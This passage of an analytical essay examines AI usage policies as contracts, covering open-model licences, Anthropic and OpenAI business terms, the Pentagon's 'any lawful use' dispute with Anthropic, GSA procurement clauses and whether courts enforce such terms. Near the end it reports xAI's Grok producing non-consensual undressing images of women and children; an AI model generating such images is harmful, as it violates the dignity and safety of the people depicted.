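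McDuff and colleagues, some of whom helped design RAILs, reply that legislation is too slow and too general to handle every model's weaknesses. A translation model that makes frequent mistakes may be fine for a holiday but dangerous for medical documents, and its developers know this before any legislator does. McDuff and colleagues present use restrictions as optional for developers. A French government centre that advises on digital regulation also prefers open models whose licences prohibit unethical uses.

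The reply is convincing when a team would otherwise keep its model private, because a restricted release still gives people more freedom than no release. It doesn't apply to Google or OpenAI, which have released models under Apache 2.0 anyway. For companies like these, a restriction is useful only if it would change what someone does. Scammers are unlikely to read the licence, and fraud is already illegal. A hospital or an arms manufacturer with a legal department probably would read it, so the clauses are most likely to affect lawful uses by careful organisations. Some of those uses are dangerous, but they include the ones that open-source developers most want to protect.

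## How do business contracts handle AI safety terms?

A business that buys access to a hosted model usually has to follow the developer's usage policy, decide for itself when a person should check the output, and bear most of the cost if something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the Services Agreement that OpenAI introduced in May 2025 cover similar subjects but divide some risks differently.

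### Who bears which risk?

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Customer and its users must comply, and the customer must answer reasonable questions about its use | Customer must comply and must not let its users break the rules | Customer |
| Human review | Customer decides where it is appropriate | Customer judges whether outputs are accurate and suitable | Customer |
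| Changes to the service | No promise of notice | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality | Mostly the customer |
| Incidents | Customer must report a compromised account | Customer must report unauthorised access | Customer, if the model itself fails |
| Suspension | For a suspected violation, a threat to the service, a legal bar or a large rise in costs | For a violation, a legal requirement or a "Security Emergency" | Customer |
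| Audit | No right to audit Anthropic | A copy of the latest security audit report, once a year | Mostly the customer |
| Intellectual property claims | Anthropic defends paid use that follows the terms | OpenAI defends the customer, with exceptions | Developer, unless an exception applies |
| Other claims by outsiders | Customer defends Anthropic if the claim concerns its inputs or a violation | Customer defends OpenAI if the claim concerns its content, its application or a violation | Customer |

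OpenAI promises to notify customers if an update removes functions, but not if it makes the product less safe. If an update made a medical chatbot more likely to recommend doses, OpenAI probably wouldn't have to tell the clinic that runs it, because the chatbot could still do everything it did before. When OpenAI gives notice, the customer has five business days to decide whether to leave.

Neither contract requires the developer to tell customers when it discovers a dangerous flaw in a model. Both companies cover personal data in a separate addendum, and under European law a company that processes such data for a customer must report breaches. But that duty doesn't apply when a model starts giving dangerous advice, because no data has leaked. The audit reports also cover OpenAI's security controls and not how its models behave.

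OpenAI can suspend a customer who has broken no rule, because its definition of a security emergency includes any use that could reasonably create a "credible risk of harm" to a third party. Anthropic's contract has no such general power, so Anthropic depends more on having the right rule in its usage policy. Anthropic accepts no liability for a customer's losses from a suspension. Courts often read an unclear clause against the company that wrote it. Under Anthropic's terms, however, neither side is to be treated as the drafter, even though most customers had no part in the drafting.

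The protection AI companies offer customers against intellectual property claims often depends on safe use. Anthropic covers only use that follows its terms, so a customer that breaks the usage policy may lose protection. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers lose protection for a model's output if they disabled, ignored or didn't use the relevant safety features. Microsoft and Google attached similar conditions when they introduced their protections in 2023. These conditions give customers a financial reason to leave safeguards on, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI makes a similar promise to pay if the output injures someone.

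### A three-year contract

Suppose a warehouse company signs a three-year contract on 1 October 2025 for an AI model, which it uses to answer customers' emails. In January 2027, it connects the model to driverless forklifts that act without human approval. By then, the model's developer has adopted the same policy changes that Anthropic made on 12 November 2026, including the rule that a qualified person must be able to watch and stop such machines at any time. Whether that rule binds the company depends on how the contract refers to the policy.

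| Change after signing | Policy "as updated" | Version fixed at signing | Updates apply unless they materially reduce the customer's rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must be able to stop each forklift | Binds | Does not bind before October 2028 | Probably does not bind, but the developer could dispute this |
| A new example clarifies an existing weapons ban | Binds | The old wording applies, probably with the same result | Binds |
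| The developer drops its review rule for automated news | The customer no longer has to review | The customer must still review | The customer no longer has to review |

Anthropic's standard terms incorporate its usage policy, including later updates. Anthropic says it emails customers when the policy changes, and it gave five weeks' notice of its hardware rules. That is plenty of time for a company still planning its forklift fleet, but it might be too little for one that has to refit a fleet already in use. Under the standard terms, the customer can leave at any time and Anthropic can end the contract with 30 days' notice, so a company that wants a firm three-year commitment has to negotiate one.

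If the contract fixes the policy version at signing, the company can run its forklifts for 21 months without the new controls. OpenAI's agreement nearly does this for customers who sign an order form, with several exceptions. It applies the policy in force at the latest order or renewal, and an order can be a purchase on OpenAI's website. If an employee buys 20 more licences in 2027, the company may have accepted a new safety policy without its legal department noticing.

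When a customer first uses a feature that OpenAI launched after the contract was signed, OpenAI's updated terms apply to that feature immediately. For example, if a warehouse starts running its forklifts through a new agent service, the later rules bind it. The agreement is less clear about whether the older policy still covers the customer's older uses. One clause limits the update to the new feature, but the definition of OpenAI's policies adopts the versions in force when the customer first uses a new service, without limiting them to that service.

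For customers who order online, the definition appears to fix their version too, but the clause on updates exempts only signed order forms. OpenAI tells customers who dislike an update that they may stop using the service or terminate under Section 11. However, that section allows termination only for an uncured breach or when the other side becomes insolvent or closes down. A customer with a minimum spending commitment could stop using the model and still have to pay for it.

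The last kind of clause would lead to an argument about the word "materially". The warehouse company could say it had the right to use the model for any purpose the old policy allowed, and now has to pay for supervisors and emergency stops. The developer could reply that the company had no forklifts when it signed and has lost nothing. I expect the company would win if the controls are expensive, but neither side could be sure.

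A test like this tends to let minor clarifications through and block restrictions that would change what customers do. It protects customers from arbitrary new rules, but it equally blocks rules that prevent injuries. An older OpenAI agreement for government buyers used a related test, under which a material update applied only if the customer agreed, and using a new service counted as agreement. That wording also blocks material changes in the customer's favour until the customer accepts them, whereas a test based on reduced rights would let them apply automatically.

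All these contracts can make an exception for changes in the law. Anthropic's updates for legal reasons take effect immediately, and OpenAI's apply even to orders already signed. If a legislature required emergency stops on driverless forklifts, the company would have to install them whichever clause it had signed.

### Who pays if a forklift injures someone?

Which version of the usage policy applies can also decide who pays after an accident. Suppose a forklift without an emergency stop injures a visitor, who sues the developer. Anthropic's wording requires the customer to defend the developer against claims related to a violation of the usage policy. If the emergency stop rule applies to the warehouse company, the company has violated the policy and must cover any judgment. If the contract fixed the older version, the company may owe the developer nothing, unless the claim also concerns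 the company's inputs.

OpenAI's customers are more exposed because they must cover claims related to their own applications even if they followed every rule. A forklift system built on OpenAI's models would probably count as such an application. In both companies' contracts, the usual limit on liability doesn't apply to the customer's duty to cover claims.

The limit does apply when the customer tries to recover its own losses from the developer. A customer that pays $200,000 a year for the model and loses $5 million in a lawsuit could recover at most $200,000, unless an exception applied. Recovering even that amount could be difficult, because both contracts also exclude most indirect losses.

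OpenAI's agreement states that it creates no rights for third parties, so the people the usage policy is supposed to protect can't use the contract to enforce the safety rules and have to rely on other law.

### Where the wording comes from

Business AI contracts take most of their structure from older software contracts. Long before cloud companies sold language models, they were limiting their liability to 12 months' fees, selling services "as is" and promising to replace software that infringed a patent. OpenAI's agreement classifies its services as "commercial computer software" for federal buyers. Its most detailed clauses cover data security and intellectual property, which software lawyers have dealt with for decades. Its terms are much less detailed on models that behave dangerously.

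Mistakes show how AI companies reuse their own forms. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* send disputes to arbitration under "the region-specific processes below", but list only one process, in San Francisco. The commercial terms list two, so the drafter evidently deleted the European one and left the introduction unchanged. In OpenAI's agreement, section 16.14 refers to itself as section 16.15. The same mistake is in the version that OpenAI prepared for US government buyers, which the government approved in April 2026. That version also removes the limit on liability for injuries or deaths that result from the negligence of a "licensor", a word that the agreement never defines and that probably came from a software licence. These mistakes are harmless, but drafters who reuse a form also leave out whatever it omits, such as a clause on dangerous model behaviour.

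### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI replaced its *Business Terms* (2023) with a Services Agreement that changed several safety-related clauses. The new agreement took effect on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

| Subject | November 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Customer evaluates output, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate" | Customer evaluates output, with no mention of human review |
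| Suspension for breaking policies | For repeated or material violations | For any violation |
| Intellectual property protection | Excludes claims arising from the customer's failure to comply with the agreement | No general exclusion of this kind |
| Policies the customer must follow | Three named policies and any others OpenAI provides in writing | Three named policies |
| Security audits | No right to a report | A copy of the latest report once a year |

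The revision did more to clarify the terms between OpenAI and its customers than to reduce the danger to outsiders. Customers gained audit reports, a clearer list of policies and broader protection against intellectual property claims, while OpenAI gained a wider power to suspend them. The revision also dropped the wording on human review, but this probably matters little because OpenAI's *Business Terms* had already left customers to decide when review was appropriate.

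The new agreement doesn't link these changes to an incident, ruling or law. Its detailed rules on renewals, extra licences and authorised purchasers suggest that OpenAI wanted a contract better suited to large subscriptions, so business growth is the more likely cause.

OpenAI also changed which document takes precedence in a conflict. Its older government agreement ranked OpenAI's policies above the order form, but the Services Agreement ranks the order form first and the usage policy last. A sentence in a signed order can therefore override a public prohibition, which makes exceptions easier to write and harder for outsiders to find.

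Since then, the main contract has changed little, while the documents attached to it have changed often. OpenAI updated the agreement in December 2025, effective January 2026, but ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes several clauses from the new version that match the May text. One change ConductAtlas (2026) recorded the following May removed the words "Services agreement" from a page header. By contrast, ConductAtlas had captured 12 versions of OpenAI's service terms by October 2026 and rated five changes as important. The latest added rules for a tool that creates synthetic voices. Customers need consent to copy a real person's voice, must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, and get no protection from OpenAI against intellectual property claims over it.

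The service terms now cover agents too. Customers are responsible for what the agents do and must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences." This wording can cover new kinds of agents without being revised, but a warehouse manager can't tell from it whether a forklift needs an emergency stop. Anthropic's hardware rule is specific enough to settle that, but it applies only to the machines it describes.

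Anthropic also relies on attached documents. Its commercial terms, which ConductAtlas dates to June 2025, now incorporate a usage policy from November 2026. In the help article *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, Anthropic adds examples, such as a ban on using agents to track people online without notice or consent, and promises more as agents become more capable. The commercial terms don't name this article, so a customer with a fixed version of the policy could object if Anthropic used a later example to extend an old rule.

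### Model clauses for buyers

Public bodies can start from wording that favours the buyer. In 2023, a European Commission project published model clauses for buying AI, based partly on clauses the city of Amsterdam had written for algorithms. The 2023 clauses require suppliers to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, and let the buyer arrange an audit. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model clauses for government buyers.

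The European drafters had worked from a proposal for the AI Act. They revised the clauses to match the final Act in March 2025, about seven months after it came into force. The clauses leave payment, intellectual property and liability to the rest of the contract, so a buyer could adopt every clause and still accept a developer's usual limit on damages.

Model clauses can also help only if they are in the first draft. Nyarko found that the side that supplies the draft usually decides whether a standard clause appears. A city that commissions a system for benefit claims can supply its own draft, an option that a small business signing up for Claude online doesn't have.

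### Insurance exclusions

Insurance changes have given businesses another reason to negotiate. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. A business whose insurer adopts one may have to pay AI-related injury claims itself, including any share it has promised to cover for the AI developer.

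The published contracts show little sign of a response to the exclusions. Anthropic's commercial terms predate them. The main text of the OpenAI agreement approved for government buyers in April 2026 doesn't require either side to carry insurance, but that is weak evidence because the federal government normally covers its own losses. Private customers may have asked for higher liability limits or proof of insurance in unpublished contracts.

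### How little is public

ServiceNow, which sells business software, signed a three-year deal in January 2026 to build OpenAI's models into its products. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) reported that the companies didn't disclose the terms. Outsiders therefore can't tell which version of the usage policy applies, or who pays if an agent causes harm. OpenAI's standard agreement also bars either side from making public statements about the agreement without permission.

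American public companies must file some important contracts, but an ordinary purchase of AI services rarely qualifies. The negotiated contracts that are easiest to find come from government resellers. Procurement law requires some of the unusual terms in these contracts, so they are a poor guide to what a bank or hospital can get. The prediction that negotiated clauses lag behind usage policies is therefore largely untested for private business. The standard forms show how a lag could arise, but not how many customers are affected.

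## Can a government buyer force AI safety terms to change?

In January 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, decided that AI companies could no longer restrict its legal use of their models. OpenAI and xAI made agreements on that basis. Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk, a label for companies whose products could expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage.

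### The restrictions Anthropic kept

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon was using Claude under a special usage policy before the dispute began. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these bans and couldn't see how the military used the model. At first the Pentagon didn't treat the bans as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

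That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with a Pentagon official for three months. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

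The dates below come from the court's order, the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report on an AI news site.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" wording in the Pentagon's AI contracts |
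| 26 February | Anthropic refuses to drop the two bans |
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth bars defence contractors from doing business with it |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, DC |
| 8 April | The Washington appeals court declines to suspend the designation before it there |
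| 3 June | The Pentagon refuses to reconsider |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The Washington appeals court rules against Anthropic, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

### Why the courts disagreed

Anthropic needed two lawsuits because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The California case concerned a law specific to defence procurement, and the Washington case concerned a broader procurement security law from 2018.

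In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that a few days before Hegseth called Anthropic a danger, he had threatened to declare it essential to national security.

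The Washington majority read the 2018 law to cover the risk that anyone, for any motive, might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the buyer needs. Anthropic replied that it had no remote kill switch. But it shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the judges wrote that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions (it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber"). They also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim because, in their view, the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

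Every AI developer retrains its models, so that risk doesn't distinguish Anthropic from its competitors. The Pentagon's other reasons were Anthropic's refusal of the term and an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic suggested the incident was a misunderstanding. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law targets sabotage and deception, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that the next supplier would also have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

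Anthropic similarly argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

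Neither court questions the Pentagon's right to insist on "any lawful use" and buy from someone else if a company refuses. They disagree about whether the Pentagon may also punish the company.

### What the procurement rules say

In a January memo, Hegseth told officials to "incorporate standard 'any lawful use' language" into every contract for AI services (Defense One, 2026). *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) adds that they had 180 days to do so, which put the deadline in early July. Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". This instruction could cover a model's trained refusals as well as its contract terms. The Pentagon had not published the standard clause when LexBlog, a site for law-firm commentary, described the memo.

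An "any lawful use" clause matters only where the law permits something the company would forbid. Suppose an agency lawfully buys location records on millions of Americans. Under Anthropic's terms, the agency couldn't use Claude to turn them into a profile of each person. If the contract allows any lawful use, it can do so unless some other law prohibits it.

In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many federal contracts, proposed similar wording for civilian agencies. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the proposed terms, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", although the supplier wouldn't have had to retrain its model. An agency and a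 supplier could still have agreed on different licence terms for a particular order.

GSA withdrew the broad licence in June after industry objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new draft limited the government's use to the purposes and scope of each contract. An agency that bought a chatbot to answer questions about benefits could no longer rely on the clause to use it for investigating claimants.

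The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes it as a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. It doesn't mention the broad licence returning, but suppliers' usage policies are still weak. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the clause takes precedence over any conflicting policy or terms of service. An agency could therefore argue that a usage policy can't forbid something the contract expressly requires.

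### What OpenAI agreed to

Hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI has published only parts of the agreement. Tillipman compares the published parts with the terms Anthropic wanted. They also differ from OpenAI's public usage policy.

| | OpenAI's public usage policy | Its Pentagon agreement, as disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans "weapons development, procurement, or use" | Allows any lawful use and refers to existing Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons |
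| Surveillance | Bans several practices, including real-time biometric identification | Bans intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Who interprets the rule first | OpenAI | The Pentagon |
| Which version applies | OpenAI can revise the policy | According to OpenAI, laws and policies "as they exist today" |

The surveillance ban wasn't in the original announcement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published it on 2 March, after a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. Under the new wording, the system may not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. OpenAI says intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use the system.

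Tillipman argues that the word "intentionally" could weaken the ban considerably. If an analyst asks a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts, the answer may include detailed profiles of Americans. The Pentagon could say it was investigating the foreigner and collected the information about Americans incidentally. The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" may also tie the ban to the government's own reading of those laws.

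OpenAI's contract refers to the laws as they stand today, much as a business contract can fix the usage policy on the day of signing. If the Pentagon later loosened its rules on autonomous weapons, the older rules would still apply under the contract, which could protect people. But only the parties can enforce that term, and a contractor who objects often has to keep working and seek money afterwards. Many defence AI deals also seem to use a flexible type of agreement that falls outside the ordinary procurement rules and has only the dispute procedures the parties negotiate. OpenAI hasn't said which type of agreement it signed.

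OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards. It says it runs the models only in the cloud, controls access and can update its classifiers. Anthropic had explicit bans but couldn't see or stop violations in its models for national security customers. OpenAI's arrangement could protect people better in practice if the Pentagon lets the safeguards block lawful requests. The disclosed wording doesn't make clear whether it does, and the January memo suggests that the Pentagon wouldn't want to.

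xAI had agreed to "all lawful uses" on 23 February, the day before Hegseth's meeting with Anthropic. This probably required a smaller departure from its public terms, which don't mention conventional weapons.

### How a buyer changes the terms

The January memo was a clear trigger for revision. Bond lawyers who wanted to fix a bad clause each waited for a sign that others would change it too. A buyer as large as the Pentagon can give that sign by telling every supplier which wording it will accept.

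Competition probably mattered more here than any wish for uniform wording. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Altman told employees he assumed at least one rival, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted. If all the leading developers had refused, the Pentagon would have had to negotiate or use emergency powers. But each developer had good reason to expect a rival to accept, so refusing alone mainly meant losing the work. OpenAI also had less to give up than before, because it had deleted its explicit ban on military uses in 2024.

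The Pentagon could also threaten to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which private customers can't do. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but its lawyers estimated that the government's actions could cost it "hundreds of millions, or even multiple billions" of dollars in 2026 alone. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company about the designation, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Turns To Court After Pentagon's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*. The estimate may be high, because Anthropic needed to show serious harm in court, but much of the pressure still came from the possible loss of other customers.

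The threat didn't make Anthropic agree. Nearly nine months after the deadline, the company was still fighting the designation in court. So the Pentagon changed the terms it buys under, partly by changing suppliers, but it couldn't make every supplier offer those terms.

OpenAI's March amendment shows that employees and ordinary customers can also force a revision. No new evidence about the danger of surveillance had appeared in the few days since the deal, so OpenAI more likely acted to protect its reputation than because it had reassessed the risk. Altman said the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

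A large buyer can also strengthen safety terms. GSA's final clause requires contractors to report, within seven days, any material change that reduces a model's safety guardrails. In its standard business contract, OpenAI promises notice of lost functions but not of lost safeguards. GSA wanted to know when a product it relied on became less safe, and it had enough bargaining power to require notice. People whom an agency might watch have no similar say in the contract, although American citizens can at least vote.

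### Has the wording spread?

The phrase moved from the Pentagon's memo to GSA's civilian draft in about two months, but GSA later changed it. GSA had asked for public comments, which gave suppliers a chance to object together, whereas the Pentagon's memo was an instruction to its own officials. Suppliers kept objecting after the June revision. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) includes Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics, though their complaints included the treatment of open-source AI and rules on political bias.

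Contractors can also pass a buyer's terms on to companies that never dealt with the government. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, that company would have been responsible for its AI supplier's compliance, even though it had bought access on standard terms it couldn't negotiate. The final version of the clause applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data.

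Civilian agencies still buy from Anthropic. On 27 October, GSA announced an expanded agreement that gives federal agencies a 40% discount on Claude with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). A supplier that loses the Pentagon can therefore keep other federal customers if the courts block a wider ban.

There is little public evidence about allied governments. Europe's model clauses for public buyers add safeguards instead of lifting restrictions. But they follow the EU's AI Act, which doesn't cover military uses, so they are a poor guide to what European defence ministries accept.

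### Should a supplier set limits on the state?

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If a supplier can forbid lawful operations, an unelected executive has some control over national defence, and the next executive might choose worse limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for the military. The government's lawyer also warned at the May hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). That worry is reasonable because AI companies often revise their usage policies and most customers can't stop them. A contract that fixed the two bans and ruled out new ones would have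 dealt with much of it.

Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government that doesn't trust a supplier can simply stop buying from it. That answers the argument for the designation, but it doesn't address the claim that elected officials should decide which lawful uses are acceptable.

Amodei had separate reasons for the two bans. He considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. A manufacturer is well placed to judge the limits of its own product, and this objection should weaken as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Better models make that problem worse. Agencies could always collect more records than their staff could read, which gave people some privacy that no statute had to guarantee. AI removes that limit, and until legislators respond, a contract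 may be the only rule that specifically prohibits using AI to read those records.

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, thinks both sides expect too much from contracts. Contracts bind only the parties that sign them, and those parties can amend them privately. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the January memo, adds that "any lawful use" wording leaves the government responsible for managing the risks, while the same memo lets officials waive testing and other oversight as obstacles to speed. Anthropic's bans apply only to Claude, not to models the Pentagon buys from other suppliers, but Congress could restrict AI surveillance or autonomous weapons for every supplier.

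## Do enforcement and lawsuits show drafters which terms fail?

If a court refused to enforce a safety term, every AI company's lawyers could learn from the ruling. A company's own monitoring gives faster feedback, but mostly to that company. Feedback matters because software sellers were more likely to revise a term when they could learn from their original version what the term cost them.

Courts have given AI companies little feedback on which terms fail. The rulings on Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned how a government may treat a supplier, not whether a developer can hold a user to its policy. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, the legal scholars Henderson and Lemley (2025) found that developers had suspended accounts but had never sought damages or a court order for a breach of their terms. Henderson and Lemley think developers haven't sued because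 they might well lose.

### Could a developer win in court?

Suppose a developer releases an image model under a licence that forbids sexual images of real people without their consent. A hobbyist downloads the model and reposts it without the licence. Someone else then uses that copy to run a website that alters photographs to make people appear nude, and the developer wants to shut it down.

Copyright would be the developer's best tool because it binds people who never agreed to the developer's terms. If the developer owned a copyright in the weights, anyone would need its permission to copy them. But American copyright protects only human authorship, and an automated training process sets the billions of numbers in a model. The developer's staff choose the data and methods, which Henderson and Lemley compare to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Copyright also excludes procedures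 and methods of operation, which arguably include a model's weights.

Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley argue that the developer can't rely on this to protect the weights, because object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, and nobody writes the weights. The developer can't easily claim the weights as a compilation of its training data either, since it probably scraped most of that data from other people. It may own the software that runs the model, but the stranger can use someone else's.

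Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract law, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. The hobbyist may have breached the licence by leaving it out, but suing the hobbyist won't close the website.

The developer still has to show that the breach harmed it when it sues someone who accepted the terms. Most of the harm falls on the people in the photographs, who aren't parties to the licence. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, a 2024 case about copying public posts from the social network X, the court held that X couldn't show an injury because it didn't own its users' posts. AI companies usually disclaim ownership of their models' outputs too.

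Finally, federal copyright law can override a contract claim under state law if the contract would recreate rights that copyright law withholds. American courts disagree about when this happens. Those that follow a 1996 ruling, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, usually allow the contract claim. But the federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius, which had accused Google of copying lyrics that Genius didn't own. The judge in *Bright Data* wrote that X was trying to create its own "private copyright system".

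Safety terms have a better chance here than bans on training rival models. Henderson and Lemley imagine OpenAI suing a group that used ChatGPT for a disinformation campaign. OpenAI could argue that it objected to the deception rather than the copying, which would distinguish its claim from a copyright claim. They expect terms to do best when they are specific and have little to do with copying. That gives drafters a legal reason to prefer a clear ban on fake intimate images to a general ban on harmful use.

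### Disagreement, and a shortage of rulings

Atkinson (2025) is more optimistic about a related question, arguing in *Putting GenAI on Notice* that a website's terms bind a company that sends a bot to scrape the site if the company has actual notice of them. By the same reasoning, a licence attached to a model might bind someone who knowingly ignores it, but it wouldn't bind someone whose copy came without it.

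AI companies scrape other people's websites, so they may not want Atkinson's view to win. Henderson and Lemley suggest this as a reason developers don't sue. A developer that won a strong ruling enforcing its terms would also help the websites that object to its scraping. If it lost, the ruling could weaken the terms of the whole industry.

Most of these questions were still open in August 2026. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports no settled precedent on copyright in weights. Equitable Growth's *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework* says courts have left questions about contracts, liability and intellectual property largely unanswered. In July, a Munich court considered in *GEMA v. Suno* whether a music model's weights can infringe copyright. That ruling isn't final, and it concerns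 songwriters' rights rather than the developer's. But the ruling makes it riskier for a developer to argue that its weights contain protected works.

Some drafters have responded to the legal doubts without waiting for a court ruling. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes a standard for freely shared AI whose drafters put the "do no harm" test outside the licence, partly because licences are hard to enforce against later users. Criticism can also prompt changes. The image company Midjourney warned users who infringed copyright that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". It deleted the clause after researchers complained that it discouraged them from testing the model.

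Drafters may not hear about this kind of damage unless someone complains, because a careful researcher may obey even a clause that no court would enforce. Henderson and Lemley point to the terms of Meta's Llama 3.2, which forbid users to get around its safety measures and make no exception for good-faith research.

### What companies can see

A company that hosts its own model can enforce its terms without going to court. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended the developer of a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Anthropic's 2026 policy lets it act on suspicion alone. After acting, a company that hosts its model can read the conversations, hear the user's appeal and find out whether the rule was unclear or the user ignored it.

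| | Customer of a hosted model | Person who downloads the weights from the developer | Person who gets a copy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they agree to the terms? | Usually | Usually | Often not |
| Can the developer see the misuse? | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| Can the developer cut off access? | Yes | No | No |

Developers of downloaded models mostly learn of misuse from others. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking whether users follow a licence "severely lacking". They suggest that watermarks in outputs, or fingerprints that identify a model, could help trace misuse, though someone would still have to notice the harm. They also suggest a public channel for reporting breaches, since a university lab is unlikely to have its own investigators.

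In 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted copies of its first Llama model, but it gave up as copies spread and recipients contested the notices. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that made fake intimate images. The complaint described how the owners had modified open models. The models' developers hadn't sued anyone, although the licence for Stable Diffusion, for example, forbade using it to harass people.

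### What companies disclose

OpenAI's threat reports describe selected cases, including networks it disrupted. Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans and how many users win an appeal. OpenAI also publishes how many reports it makes to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. That number rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025.

Totals like these don't show whether a rule works. Suppose 10,000 accounts break a rule and the company catches 20% of them, so it bans 2,000. The next year only 8,000 break it, but the company catches half and bans 4,000. Bans have doubled while misuse has fallen. To tell whether misuse rose or detection improved, an outsider would need an estimate of the violations the company missed. A drafter at another company would also want to know which rule each banned user broke and how often users misunderstood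 it. The published totals don't include this information.

Companies may also have no figures for rules they don't try to enforce. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though their developers' policies restricted it. A low number of recorded violations is very weak evidence that a rule is being followed if nobody looks for breaches.

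### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs without their consent. In a paper dated 12 January, Davidson and colleagues report at least 20,000 images since 25 December.

xAI's terms already had rules on child safety, and its 2025 policy prohibited pornographic likenesses of people. That wording did leave a gap. Grok sometimes responded with a picture of the woman in a small bikini, which a user could argue wasn't pornographic. xAI probably added its explicit ban on undressing real people to close this gap.

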